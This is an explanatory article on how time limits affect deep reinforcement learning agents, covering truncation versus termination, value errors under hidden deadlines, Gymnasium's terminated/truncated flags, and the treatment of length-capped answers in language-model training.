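# Time limits in deep reinforcement learning and what agents learn about deadlines

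## Episodes, rewards and why the best action depends on the time left

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. Training usually runs in episodes. In each episode, the agent starts from some initial situation and acts for a while, and then the environment resets for the next attempt. Some episodes end because of something in the task itself, as when a walking robot falls over. This is called a termination. Others end only because a set number of steps has passed, which is called a truncation. That number of steps is the time limit, T, and an ending it causes is a timeout. Deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks do the learning, commonly uses time limits, often without giving the network the number of steps remaining.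 This can handicap the agent, because the best action in a given situation may depend on how much time is left.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) show this in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* with a toy environment called the Last Moment problem. It has two states, A and B, where a state is a description of the agent's situation. The agent starts in A, where it can either stay, which earns nothing, or jump to B, which earns a reward of 1. In B, the only available action gives a reward of −1 and keeps the agent in B. The episode ends after T steps, whichever state the agent is in.

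An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A policy can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action (Farahmand, 2025, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, textbook draft). For example, "always stay in A" is deterministic, while "in A, flip a coin" is stochastic.

### Two ways of adding up the reward

An agent that looked only at its next reward would jump at once and then pay for it until the end of the episode. Training therefore aims at the return, which is the sum of all the rewards from now on, usually with later rewards weighted less. The weight comes from a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every extra step of delay. Writing R with a subscript for the reward received at each step, the unlimited return from step t is

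$$G_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{i}\, R_{t+1+i}$$

and the return cut off at the time limit is

$$G_{t:T} = \sum_{i=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^{i}\, R_{t+1+i}$$

Here i counts the steps of delay. The next reward counts in full, the one after it has weight γ, the one after that γ², and so on. The formulas differ only in where the sum stops, but that can change whether an action is worth taking. Suppose γ = 0.99 and an agent in A jumps. Under the unlimited return, it receives 1 and then −1 on every later step. The discounted penalties add up to 99, so the jump is worth −98. If the return stops at T and the agent jumps on the last step, the jump is worth 1.

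Discounting also plays down the distant future, so it is tempting to think of it as a soft deadline. It behaves differently, though. With γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value, and it is always a hundred steps from *now*: the fade travels along with the agent, and the future looks the same from every step. A time limit sits at a fixed point and gets closer. (There is also a technical difference. An endless sum of rewards can grow without bound unless γ is below 1, whereas a sum that stops at T is finite anyway and permits γ = 1. As Pardo and colleagues note, people mostly keep γ below 1 even then.)

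An example in Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the best action can depend on the choice of return even when the environment stays the same. An agent chooses among three paths from a start state. If only the next five steps count, the paths are worth 6, 0 and 0, so the agent should take the first. With no time limit and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, they are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. The third has the highest average reward per step over the long run.

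### How an agent learns what a state is worth

Most of the methods that come up in work on time limits rely on a value function: a prediction, for each state, of the return the agent can expect from there if it goes on following its policy. The agent has to estimate this from experience. It could play an episode to the end, add up what it got, and average over many episodes, which is the Monte Carlo approach. The alternative is to learn after every single step, with the one-step temporal-difference update:

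$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here s is the state the agent was in, r the reward it just received, s′ the state it has reached, and α a small step size. The update moves the old estimate towards the target, r + γV(s′). Suppose γ = 1, α = 0.1, and the estimates are 0 for A and −2 for B. If the agent jumps from A to B and receives a reward of 1, the target is 1 + (−2) = −1, so the estimate for A moves from 0 to −0.1.

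The agent in that example used its own estimate for B in place of rewards it had not yet seen, which is called bootstrapping. When the task truly ends, there are no future rewards to estimate, so the target is r alone. The algorithm therefore needs a rule for telling whether the task has truly ended, and that rule can go wrong at a timeout.

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in a 1989 thesis, applies the same idea to pairs of states and actions. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The target becomes r plus γ times the largest Q-value available in s′. Once the estimates are good, the agent can take the action with the highest Q-value. In a small environment, the estimates fit in a table.

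Simulated robots have far too many states for a table, so a common choice for them is proximal policy optimization (PPO). In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) train a neural network that outputs action probabilities, along with a learned value function called the critic. The policy runs for a fixed number of steps. Then, for each action taken, the algorithm adds up the discounted rewards that followed within those steps, adds the critic's discounted value for the last state reached, and subtracts the critic's value for the state in which the action was taken. The result, called the advantage estimate, is roughly how much better things went than expected. This is the simplest version, and a common variant blends estimates over different lengths. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less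 likely.

The "proximal" part discourages large changes to the policy. Once an action's probability has moved about 20% from its old value in the direction the advantage favours, the objective stops rewarding further movement. Across seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 with no limit at all. In that paper, T is the length of the stretch of experience between updates, which may be much shorter than an episode, and not the time limit. Using the critic's value for the last state of that stretch is bootstrapping again, over many steps instead of one.

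### Working back from the last step

If the rules of the environment are known, backward induction can calculate the best policy under a time limit exactly, starting from the final step. The method works because the last part of a best plan is itself a best plan for the steps that remain. Bertsekas (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, illustrates this with a car journey. If the fastest route from Los Angeles to Boston goes through Chicago, then the part from Chicago to Boston must be the fastest route between those two cities. One can therefore solve the problem with one step left, use that answer to solve it with two steps left, and continue back to the start.

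In symbols, let $V_k(s)$ be the best achievable return from state s with k steps left. With no steps left there is nothing to gain, so $V_0(s) = 0$ everywhere. For every larger k,

$$V_k(s) = \max_a\,[\,r(s,a) + \gamma V_{k-1}(s')\,]$$

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. (If chance plays a part, the formula uses the average over possible next states.)

In the Last Moment problem with γ = 1, the best action in A depends on how many steps are left. With one step left, staying earns 0 and jumping earns 1, so the agent should jump. With two steps left, staying is worth 1, because the agent can still jump on the last step. Jumping immediately earns 1 and then loses 1, for a total of 0, so the agent should stay. In general, jumping with k steps left earns 1 and then loses 1 on each of the k − 1 steps that follow, for a total of 2 − k, while waiting to jump on the last step is always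 worth 1. The best plan for an episode of T steps is therefore to stay T − 1 times and then jump.

The agent is in A throughout and the rewards never change, yet the best action changes on the final step. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states the general result that, with a finite horizon, the optimal decision rule generally varies with the time step. It does not have to, however. In the Last Moment problem, the return from jumping now minus the return from jumping one step later is 1 − 2γ whenever at least two steps remain. If γ is below one half, this difference is positive, so the agent should always jump immediately and the deadline does not affect the policy. If γ is above one half, the agent should wait until the last step and then jump.

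Where the deadline matters, it often matters only near the end. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026) is a physics paper that computes policies in the same way. It divides a finite-horizon policy into a stationary phase, during which the best action in each state stays the same, and a non-stationary phase near the end, as the remaining rewards dwindle. In the Last Moment problem, the non-stationary phase lasts one step.

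A short horizon limits how many future steps of reward the objective counts. It differs from a deadline because it produces last-minute behaviour only if it runs out. Kaelbling and colleagues describe two ways to use a horizon of h steps. One agent takes the best action for h steps remaining, then the best action for h − 1, and so on down to 1. Another always acts as if h steps remained, which engineers call receding-horizon control. In state A with h = 5, the second agent stays, because staying is right with five steps left. On the next step it again acts as if five steps remained, so it stays again and never jumps.

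### A stack of copies

This seems to conflict with the Markov property, the basic assumption in reinforcement learning theory that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. In the Last Moment problem with a time limit, when the agent chooses to stay in A, the episode sometimes continues from A and sometimes ends, and the state A alone does not determine which.

Pardo and colleagues resolve this by picturing T copies of the environment stacked on top of each other, one for each step. The agent begins in the top copy, and every action moves it to some state in the copy below. Beneath these T copies is one more, where the episode can only end. In the Last Moment problem with T = 3, an agent that stays in A moves from A in the top copy to A in the middle copy, then to A in the bottom copy. If it jumps from there, the episode ends before it can receive the trap's penalty.

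In the stack, "A with three steps left" and "A with one step left" are different states, so the Markov property holds again. The value function now takes two inputs, the state s and the remaining time T − t, and gives the average cut-off return under the agent's policy from s with that many steps left. A policy that changes as the deadline approaches becomes an ordinary fixed policy on the stack. However, the table is larger, since two states and a limit of 1,000 steps make 2,000 entries. The same rules also apply in every copy, and an algorithm that treats the copies as unrelated makes no use of this. In *Reinforcement Learning with Time*, Harada (1997) set out to avoid that inefficiency.

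All of this was already known in control theory. Richard Bellman had stated the principle behind backward induction by the time of *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954). Kaelbling and colleagues wrote in 1996 that an agent's policy may change as its remaining lifetime shrinks, and that a system with a hard deadline calls for a finite-horizon model. Deep reinforcement learning nevertheless developed mostly around the infinite-horizon discounted return, which Kaelbling and colleagues said was popular largely because it is easier to handle mathematically. An agent that maximizes this return and observes the full state loses nothing by ignoring the time, so there is little reason to consider it. Bertsekas observed in 2019 that the reinforcement learning literature dealt mostly with infinite-horizon problems. Pardo and colleagues found that researchers had largely overlooked the remaining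 time, including when designing popular benchmarks, even though those benchmarks had time limits.

### Jumping without a clock

A time-aware agent receives the remaining time as part of its input, or can work it out exactly from that input. A time-unaware agent trains under a time limit with no time in its input, so it sees A or B but cannot tell which copy in the stack it is in. Pardo and colleagues write that such an agent cannot master the Last Moment problem when T is greater than 1, and that its best feasible policy is to stay in place.

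The first half of that is right, but the second half has a small exception at T = 2. An agent that sees only the current state must jump from A with the same probability p on every step. With two steps and no discounting, jumping on the first step earns 0 overall and jumping on the second earns 1. The agent earns 1 only if it stays and then jumps, so its average return is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = ½, compared with 0 for always staying or always jumping.

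At T = 3 the exception disappears. A jump on the first step now earns −1, a jump on the second earns 0 and a jump on the third earns 1, so the average is

$$-p + p(1-p)^2 = -p^2(2-p)$$

which is negative for any p above zero. Longer episodes only make it worse, because each extra step at the start adds another chance to jump too early. From T = 3 onwards staying put is the best such an agent can do. (With γ = 0.99 and T = 3, jumping about once in 200 steps does come out ahead of staying, by roughly 0.00005.)

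So the claim of Pardo and colleagues holds for deterministic policies at every T above 1, counting the tie at T = 2, and for all policies from T = 3. A Q-learning agent that always takes its highest-valued action cannot use the coin flip, while PPO, which learns probabilities, could in principle find it. Even then, PPO would average a quarter of a point per episode, while a time-aware agent can earn the full point every time.

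## What an agent learns when the time limit is hidden

An agent that can't observe the time left fails at the Last Moment problem because the best action changes on the final step. In many other tasks, the best action barely depends on the time left, but a hidden time limit can still harm learning through the value function. The agent uses its value estimates to judge which actions worked, and without knowing the time left, it has to give the same estimate to situations with very different amounts of reward ahead of them.

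### An ending that looks random

A task is partially observable when the agent's input leaves out information that affects what happens next. Situations that differ only in that information then look identical to the agent, which is called state aliasing. When the time limit is hidden, the missing information is the remaining time, as with state A in the Last Moment problem.

Pardo and colleagues point out that a time-unaware agent can only interpret timeouts as chance events, and that how likely they seem depends on its own behavior, even when the environment and time limit stay the same. If the agent stays in its start state for a whole episode of T steps, a timeout follows one of its T actions there, so the chance of a timeout from that state appears to be 1/T. If it always leaves the start state immediately and never returns, the chance appears to be zero.

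Most policies fall in between. In the Last Moment problem with T = 3, an agent that chooses its action in state A by coin flip acts from A 1.75 times per episode on average. In a quarter of episodes it is still acting from A on the last step, so a timeout follows one in seven of its actions there (0.25/1.75).

When the time limit is hidden, the apparent rules of the environment shift as the policy changes during training, which is awkward for algorithms that reuse old experience. The problem can also appear late in training, because a simulated walker that falls over after fifty steps never reaches a limit of 1,000. Pardo and colleagues found that PPO agents that couldn't see the remaining time often kept pace with time-aware ones early on and then levelled off, for example on Walker2d and Humanoid. Their explanation is that better agents reach the time limit more often, and only then get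 inconsistent returns from seemingly similar states.

### One state and a thousand steps

The target for the one-step update from the previous section is r + γV(s′) if the task continues and r alone if it has ended. In the standard simulated-robot benchmarks that Pardo and colleagues used, a timeout counted as an ending by default. A time-unaware agent in such a benchmark therefore receives both targets for what looks like the same state, and its value estimate settles between the two.

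A task with only one state shows where that compromise lies. Let the reward be 1 on every step, with T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99. With k steps left, the true value is

$$V_k = 1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

The value is almost exactly 100 at the start of the episode and 1 on the last step. Most of the fall comes late, since the value is still about 95 with 300 steps left and 63 with 100 left.

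A time-unaware agent has a single number, V, for all thousand steps. On 999 of them the target is 1 + 0.99V, and on the last one it is 1. The estimate stops moving, on average, when

$$V = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.999\,V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.999} \approx 91$$

At that point, each ordinary step raises the estimate by about 0.09 and the timeout lowers it by about 90 (before multiplying by the step size), and these changes cancel over the episode.

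A Monte Carlo learner, which averages full returns, gets a slightly different answer of about 90.1. This is the average of the values from $V_1$ to $V_{1000}$, each of which it sees once per episode. The two methods nearly agree here because of the discounting. With γ = 1, the one-step answer is 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000, while the average of full returns is 500.5.

A 1994 result explains the gap. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed that when states are aliased, one-step temporal-difference learning under a fixed policy converges to an average of the one-step targets over the hidden states, weighted by how often the agent is in each. This generally differs from the average of the hidden states' true values. They proved a similar result for Q-learning, where the learned values also depend on the policy the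 agent follows while it learns. With full observability, the values would not depend on that policy, provided the agent kept trying every action in every state.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) describes this as solving a different task, one that treats each observation as a full state and blends the hidden situations behind it into fixed probabilities. One-step learning finds the correct values for that blended task, while Monte Carlo learning averages the true values of the hidden situations.

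In the one-state example, the blended task has no deadline. It ends with probability 1/1,000 after every step, so with no discounting it has another 1,000 steps to go on average, whether it is on step 1 or step 999. A real episode has an average of 500.5 steps to go from a randomly chosen step.

So the learned value is timeless, but it is not the value of a task without a limit. That would be 100 at γ = 0.99, and infinite with no discounting. A hidden limit works like extra discounting, with γ replaced by γ(1 − 1/T), and the agent becomes more short-sighted as T gets smaller:

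| Time limit and discount | True value, first step to last | One-step answer | Average of full returns | Value with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 50, γ = 0.99 | 39.5 to 1 | 33.6 | 21.8 | 100 |
| T = 300, γ = 0.99 | 95.1 to 1 | 75.2 | 68.6 | 100 |
| T = 1,000, γ = 0.99 | 100 to 1 | 91.0 | 90.1 | 100 |
| T = 1,000, γ = 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 1,000 | 500.5 | infinite |

The chance of ending is constant only in this example. When there are many states, each has its own apparent chance of ending, which depends on when the agent tends to be there. A robot that runs forwards is usually far down the track when time runs out, so if its input includes its position, the far end of the track will look like a place where episodes tend to stop.

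In practice, PPO's critic often learns from a mixture of one-step learning and full returns, set by a parameter λ that runs from 0 (one-step only) to 1 (full returns only). Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, recommend λ = 0.9 for simulated robots. In the one-state task with T = 1,000, this setting gives a value of 90.9 with γ = 0.99 and 991 with γ = 1. Both are close to the one-step answers, because at λ = 0.9 most of the weight falls on the next ten steps or so.

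Allen and colleagues use the disagreement between different settings of λ to test for missing information. They prove that this disagreement is zero whenever the agent sees the full state, and almost always above zero for a broad class of partially observable tasks. The exceptions include a small task they constructed in which the differences cancel exactly, though adding a little random memory to the agent usually brings them back. For a hidden time limit, the test depends heavily on the discount factor. In the example, the gap between λ = 0 and λ = 1 is 499.5 with no discounting but only 0.9 at γ = 0.99, which could easily be lost in the noise of a trained network.

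Whichever method the agent uses, a single estimate of a state's value cannot be accurate both early and late in the episode. If a state is worth 100 at one time and 1 at another, any single estimate is wrong by at least 49.5 at one of them. The same conflict can arise with shorter time limits within an episode. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, studied agents in which a high-level policy sets a new subgoal every few steps and a low-level policy pursues it. A subgoal has a different value with six steps left than with five, so a value function that doesn't account for the steps remaining can get incompatible targets for the same input. Their method therefore keeps a separate value for each number of steps remaining.

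### Three agents in a small grid

Pardo and colleagues used a task called the Two-Goal Gridworld to show how wrong estimates lead to bad decisions, which a task with only one state cannot show. On each step, the agent can move up, down, left or right on a grid, or stay put. Reaching the top-right cell gives a reward of 50, and reaching the bottom-left cell gives 20. Each move has a penalty of 1, while staying put has none. Each episode starts in a random cell and ends when the agent reaches either goal or after T = 3 steps.

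They trained three agents with tabular Q-learning and γ = 0.99, until the values converged. All three acted at random during training, so they differed only in how they turned experience into values:

- The time-aware agent had a separate table of values for each time step.
- The time-unaware agent had one table and treated a timeout as a true ending.
- The third agent also had one table, but used partial-episode bootstrapping: at a timeout, it went on counting the estimated value of the cell it had reached, as if the episode had continued.

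The time-aware agent learned the best policy for three-step episodes, which is to go to the closest goal if there is enough time and to stay put otherwise.

For the time-unaware agent, a cell next to the larger goal is worth 49, the reward of 50 minus the cost of the move. The time limit makes no difference there, since the episode ends at the goal anyway. In any other cell, the agent may have one, two or three steps left, about equally often. After two thirds of its moves it goes on to count the value of the next cell, and after one third the episode ends and it has only paid for the move. Pardo and colleagues write the result as

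$$v(s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\left(-1 + \gamma \max_{s'} v(s')\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1)$$

where s′ ranges over the neighbouring cells. This simplifies to −1 plus 0.66 times the best neighbouring value. Two steps from the larger goal it gives about 31.3, and three steps away about 19.7. (The two thirds is an approximation. Near a goal, some episodes have already finished there before the last step, so timeouts are slightly rarer.)

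The table compares this with the values the other two agents should learn, ignoring the smaller goal:

| Steps to the larger goal | Time-unaware | Time-aware, 3 steps left | Time-aware, 2 left | Time-aware, 1 left | Partial-episode bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 0 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 0 | 0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44.6 |

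The bottom row shows the problem most clearly. An agent that starts four steps from the goal cannot reach it in a three-step episode, so the best it can do is stay put and receive no reward. The time-unaware agent nevertheless estimates the cell's value at 12. It makes three moves, is penalized for each, and runs out of time.

Pardo and colleagues report that this agent always tries to reach the closest goal, even without enough time to get there. By their formula, it should make a small exception and choose the larger goal when that goal is no more than two steps further away than the smaller one. For example, from a cell three steps from the larger goal and one step from the smaller, going to the larger goal would be worth 19.7 and going to the smaller one 19. If the larger goal is any further away than that, the smaller one is worth more, since every extra step multiplies the value by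 about 0.66.

The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping always heads for the larger goal, which is the best policy if time is unlimited. Even from seven steps away, it values that goal at about 40, compared with 19 for stepping into an adjacent smaller one. It would do badly under the three-step limit, but it was learning a different objective. The time-unaware agent's policy is wrong for both objectives, because it counts too much reward from beyond the limit to stay put when it should, and too little to make the long walk to the larger goal.

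This is odd because an agent doesn't need a clock to play well within three steps. It could head for a goal from any cell within three steps of one and stay put everywhere else. If it starts within range and walks straight there, it always has enough time. The time-unaware agent could represent this policy, but the values it learns lead it to a different one.

### How the values leak

Pardo and colleagues describe this as a leakage of value to cells from which the goal is out of reach. If an agent is three steps from the larger goal with two steps left, it cannot get there. But if it moves closer, the update uses the table entry for the next cell, 31.3. That entry also includes episodes that started in the next cell with a full three steps left, which an agent arriving from further out can never have. The one-step update uses the same entry in both cases, so in effect each move gives the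 agent a chance of regaining the time it has used.

Singh and colleagues give a simple example of the same failure. Two starting points each lead, with no immediate reward, to places that look identical to the agent. A reward of 2 reliably follows a step later for only one of the starting points. One-step learning gives both the same value because it uses only the immediate reward and the estimate for what comes next, which are the same for both.

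Monte Carlo methods avoid the leak because they add up the rewards the agent actually received and never use the estimate for the next cell. Suppose an agent always walks towards the larger goal, and passes through each cell equally often with three, two and one steps left. Two steps from the goal, its average return is 31.3, as before. Three steps away, it has one success worth 46.0 for every two failures worth about −2 and −1, so its average return is 14.3 instead of 19.7. Four steps away, it never succeeds and its average return is about −2, so it can learn that staying put is better there.

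The estimate of 14.3 is still a blend of different situations, so full returns do not cure the aliasing. In the gridworld the blend can sort itself out. Once the agent learns to stay put in the distant cells, it almost never arrives three steps from the goal with too little time, and its estimate there climbs towards 46. Nothing similar can happen in the Last Moment problem, where a good policy passes through A on every step. Pardo and colleagues note that Monte Carlo methods cannot learn the best policy there without the remaining time. (A revised version of their paper includes the coin-flip exception at T = 2.)

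### A flat line where there should be a slope

InvertedPendulum is a simulated task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to T = 1,000 steps. It closely resembles the one-state example, because a balanced pole looks much the same on step 10 as on step 990 and the agent earns reward at a steady rate.

Pardo and colleagues trained PPO on the task with and without the remaining time in its input, and plotted the estimated values over an episode. The time-aware agent quickly learned the correct curve. With γ = 0.99, its estimate started near 100, stayed high for most of the episode and dropped steeply towards the end. With γ = 1, it fell in a straight line from about 1,000. The time-unaware agent learned more slowly and gave a constant estimate throughout the episode.

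A constant estimate also distorts PPO's advantage estimates, which compare what happened with what the critic predicted. In the one-state example with one-step learning, the critic predicts 91 on the last step of a perfect episode and the agent receives 1, so the advantage is −90. This makes whatever the agent did on that step look like a terrible mistake. With no discounting, the advantage is −999. Small positive errors on all the other steps make up for this on average, but the learning signal becomes very noisy. This fits the results from Pardo and colleagues' wider set of simulated robots, where PPO without a clock often diverged drastically at γ = 1. They attributed the divergence mainly to larger conflicts between undiscounted returns.

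### Why agents often get away with it

Agents do perhaps surprisingly well under hidden time limits. General theory does not settle how much harm to expect. Kaelbling and colleagues wrote that Q-learning handles small departures from the Markov property well, although it can oscillate in some simple environments. Singh and colleagues were more pessimistic, and constructed a task with two states that look the same to the agent but require opposite actions. The right action earns R and the wrong one loses R. An agent that could tell the states apart would earn R on every step, while the best fixed choice of action earns R once and then loses R forever. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the fixed choice has a return of −98, compared with 100 for the agent that can tell the states apart.

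Hidden time limits usually cause milder confusion between states, and Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons. The limit may be so long that the agent hardly ever reaches it, as with the five-minute limit in the Arcade Learning Environment's Atari games. The agent may rarely see the same state at different times, or its input may contain something that tracks the time, such as how far a robot has run. A memory of past observations can also help.

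A low discount factor also limits the confusion. With γ = 0.9 in the one-state task, the true value stays within 1% of 10 until the last 43 steps, and the one-step answer is 9.9. The agent's estimate is badly wrong only near the end of the episode, and those errors hardly affect much earlier decisions.

An earlier workshop version of the paper adds another reason: the agent may still rank actions correctly even if their values are wrong. If the hidden limit lowers every action's value in a state by the same amount, the best action stays the same. In InvertedPendulum, the timeout arrives on step 1,000 whichever way the agent pushes the cart, so the errors favour neither direction. In the gridworld, the ranking changes because the leak makes moving look better than staying.

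Andrychowicz and colleagues ran the largest test of whether timeouts matter in practice. They trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots while varying more than fifty design choices, including how the algorithm handled episodes that the time limit cut off. This choice appeared to make no difference to performance. They thought this was probably because the limit was high, at 1,000 steps, and concluded that large limits need no special treatment.

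That is good evidence for settings with γ around 0.99 and T = 1,000, where the one-state example also predicts an error of only about 9% for most of the episode. It is weaker evidence for short limits, where the error is far larger. The scoring may also have hidden some of the effect, because Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged performance over all of training, including the early stages, when a robot that keeps falling over seldom reaches step 1,000. Their experiment changed how timeouts are treated, which is different from giving the agent a clock.

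*Bridging the Gap* (2026), a paper on legged locomotion, warns that treating timeouts like real failures biases the critic's targets, because the targets then omit the value of future rewards even though the robot has not failed.

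## Deciding whether the time limit belongs to the task

How a designer should handle a timeout depends on what the time limit is for. If the goal is to collect as much reward as possible in exactly T steps, as in a timed match, the timeout is part of the task and the agent needs to see the remaining time. If the limit exists only so that the simulator can reset and give the agent a fresh start, as with a walking robot, the agent should learn as though the episode had continued, because treating the timeout as a real ending biases its critic. Pardo and colleagues proposed adding the remaining time to the agent's input in the first case and using partial-episode bootstrapping in the second.

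Treating the time limit as part of the task changes what the agent learns to do. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that must complete a set number of laps as fast as possible. If the finish line ends the task, it doesn't matter if the car crashes just beyond it. If the finish line is only a cut-off, the agent learns to drive as if the race continued, which is slower over the laps that count but safer towards the end. A rough test of whether the limit belongs to the task is to ask whether anything the designer cares about would happen on step T + 1.

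### From one flag to two

An environment is a program that must signal to the training code when an episode is over. OpenAI Gym, for years the standard interface between environments and learning algorithms, did this with a single true-or-false value called "done", which meant only that the environment needed resetting. Gym recorded the reason for the ending in a separate dictionary of extra information, under the key "TimeLimit.truncated", and many programmers did not know to look there.

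In July 2022 the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is Q-learning with a neural network). Only one handled timeouts correctly. In its *v0.25.0 Release notes*, the foundation says that most deep reinforcement learning implementations are incorrect because they mishandle timeouts.

Since version 0.26, Gym environments have returned separate "terminated" and "truncated" flags. The training code resets the environment if either flag is true, but it leaves the next state's value out of the learning target only if "terminated" is true.

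Other designs could have carried the same information. XuehaiPan (2022), in *Change done field to integers for handling truncation vs termination*, proposed making "done" an integer (0, 1 or 2). Google's TensorFlow Agents, the library behind the one correct tutorial, returned a discount factor instead. The Farama Foundation objected that old programs would keep running under either design, so the people who wrote them would never learn that anything was wrong. With the integer, "done" would have been 2 at a timeout, so a common line of code that multiplies the next state's value by 1 − done would have multiplied it by −1.

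The developers deliberately made a change that broke old code. This only partly worked, because the quickest fix is to add a line that sets "done" to "terminated or truncated" and leave the rest of the code unchanged. A GitHub user reported that line in a DQN agent.

### Is a deadline a termination?

The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* guide says that reaching a time limit counts as termination if the limit is inherent to a finite-horizon task, and that the agent's observation must include the remaining time in such tasks. Its examples of truncation include a robot going out of bounds.

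Towers and colleagues instead describe termination as depending on the state and truncation as depending on time. Taken literally, that makes the final whistle of a match a truncation and going out of bounds a termination, the reverse of the guide in both cases. The disagreement about the whistle disappears if the state includes the remaining time, as in the stack of copies, because the episode then ends when it reaches a state with no steps left. Gymnasium's standard time-limit wrapper, which counts steps and stops the episode, always reports a truncation, even when the deadline is part of the task, so someone with a real deadline has to make the environment report a termination.

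The developers debated the rule while drafting it. arjun-kg (2022), who wrote the documentation for the change, first suggested that if the agent can't see the limit, the distinction doesn't matter and one can "always safely bootstrap". A reviewer replied that this breaks the Markov assumption, and arjun-kg agreed that an agent has to see a time limit to optimize for it. The three-step gridworld supports the reviewer, since bootstrapping led to a policy suited to unlimited time rather than to the limit.

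They also disagreed about whether a task could sensibly have two time limits. arjun-kg imagined a 1,000-step task in which the agent knows the limit but trains in stretches of 50 steps. The reviewer thought this made no sense because such an agent would never reach the 1,000-step limit. arjun-kg then suggested an agent with a known lifespan of 10,000 steps that starts each 50-step stretch at a different age, but dropped the point after deciding that the lifespan had become an ordinary termination condition.

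The second example seems sound and illustrates the rule well. The agent observes its age, and death at 10,000 steps ends the task, so reaching that age is a termination. The 50-step cut-off is a convenience for training, so it is a truncation. The agent can learn correct values for a 10,000-step life even if no training episode covers all of it.

### When both happen at once

A robot can fall over on the same step that time runs out. In GitHub's *[Bug Report] TimeLimit wrapper logic has changed*, developers argued over whether "truncated" should then be true. The user araffin said it should not, because the fall ended the episode and so no truncation occurred. Gym had behaved that way for five years, and a silent change would break existing training libraries. Another developer answered that setting both flags to true gives "strictly more information", and araffin asked what anyone would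 use it for.

Code that checks only "terminated" computes the right target under either convention. Code that bootstraps whenever "truncated" is true can compute the wrong one, because it adds estimated future reward even when the robot has fallen.

According to the GitHub discussion of the original change, the old interface included the key "TimeLimit.truncated" whenever an episode reached the limit, but set it to "false" if the task had also ended on that step. The Farama Foundation's guide gives a recipe for old versions that checks only whether the key is present, so it would wrongly count the robot's fall on the time limit's last step as a timeout.

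A more serious misreading appears in a forum thread for the Ray library, *Multi-agent truncateds vs terminateds*. A user asked how to report an agent that runs out of time, and the reply recommended setting "terminated" as well, on the grounds that stopping at a time limit still counts as termination. Doing this brings back the original error, because the algorithm never bootstraps at a timeout.

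### Four cases

| Case | Does the limit belong to the task? | What the wrong choice loses |
|---|---|---|
| A timed match | Yes. Report a termination and show the agent the clock. | The agent plays as if the match continued and passes up gains available only before the whistle. |
| Endless walking | No. Report a truncation. | The values leave out future walking. An agent that sees the clock may also learn to dive forward at the end. |
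| A robot trial stopped by hand | It depends on why the operator stopped it. A safety stop is a failure, but running out of session time is not. | Counting unfinished trials as failures makes slow policies look incapable. Counting safety stops as unfinished hides real failures. |
| A language model's answer cut off at a length cap | It depends on whether the cap, or the cost of long answers, will matter in use. | A penalty can punish sound reasoning for its length. Ignoring the answer removes the pressure to finish. |

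### Answers cut off at a length cap

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In reinforcement learning for these models, each token is an action and each response is an episode (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches the maximum length. The reward typically comes only at the end, for example for a correct final answer, and is usually not discounted.

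The normal remedy for a truncation is to bootstrap from a critic's value estimate, but popular methods such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO) have no critic. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The designer therefore has to either score a cut-off answer as a failure or mask it, which means leaving it out of the update.

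*DAPO* (2025), a training system for mathematical reasoning, changed how it treated responses cut off at the length cap. By default, it penalized all of them. When it masked them instead, the score of a 32-billion-parameter model on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 30 to 36. Later, along with other changes, it added a gradual penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at the cap of 20,480. A correct answer normally earns 1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. This penalty makes brevity part of the task but avoids a sudden drop in reward at the cap.

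Masking does not always win, however. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared it with a negative reward at four successive caps, starting both versions of each stage from the same model. At 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of answers initially ran over, masking helped noticeably. The benefit shrank at 16,000 and had nearly vanished at 24,000. At 32,000, the penalty did better:

| Final stage, tested with a 32,000-token cap | Masked | Penalised |
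|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 45.1 | 48.0 |

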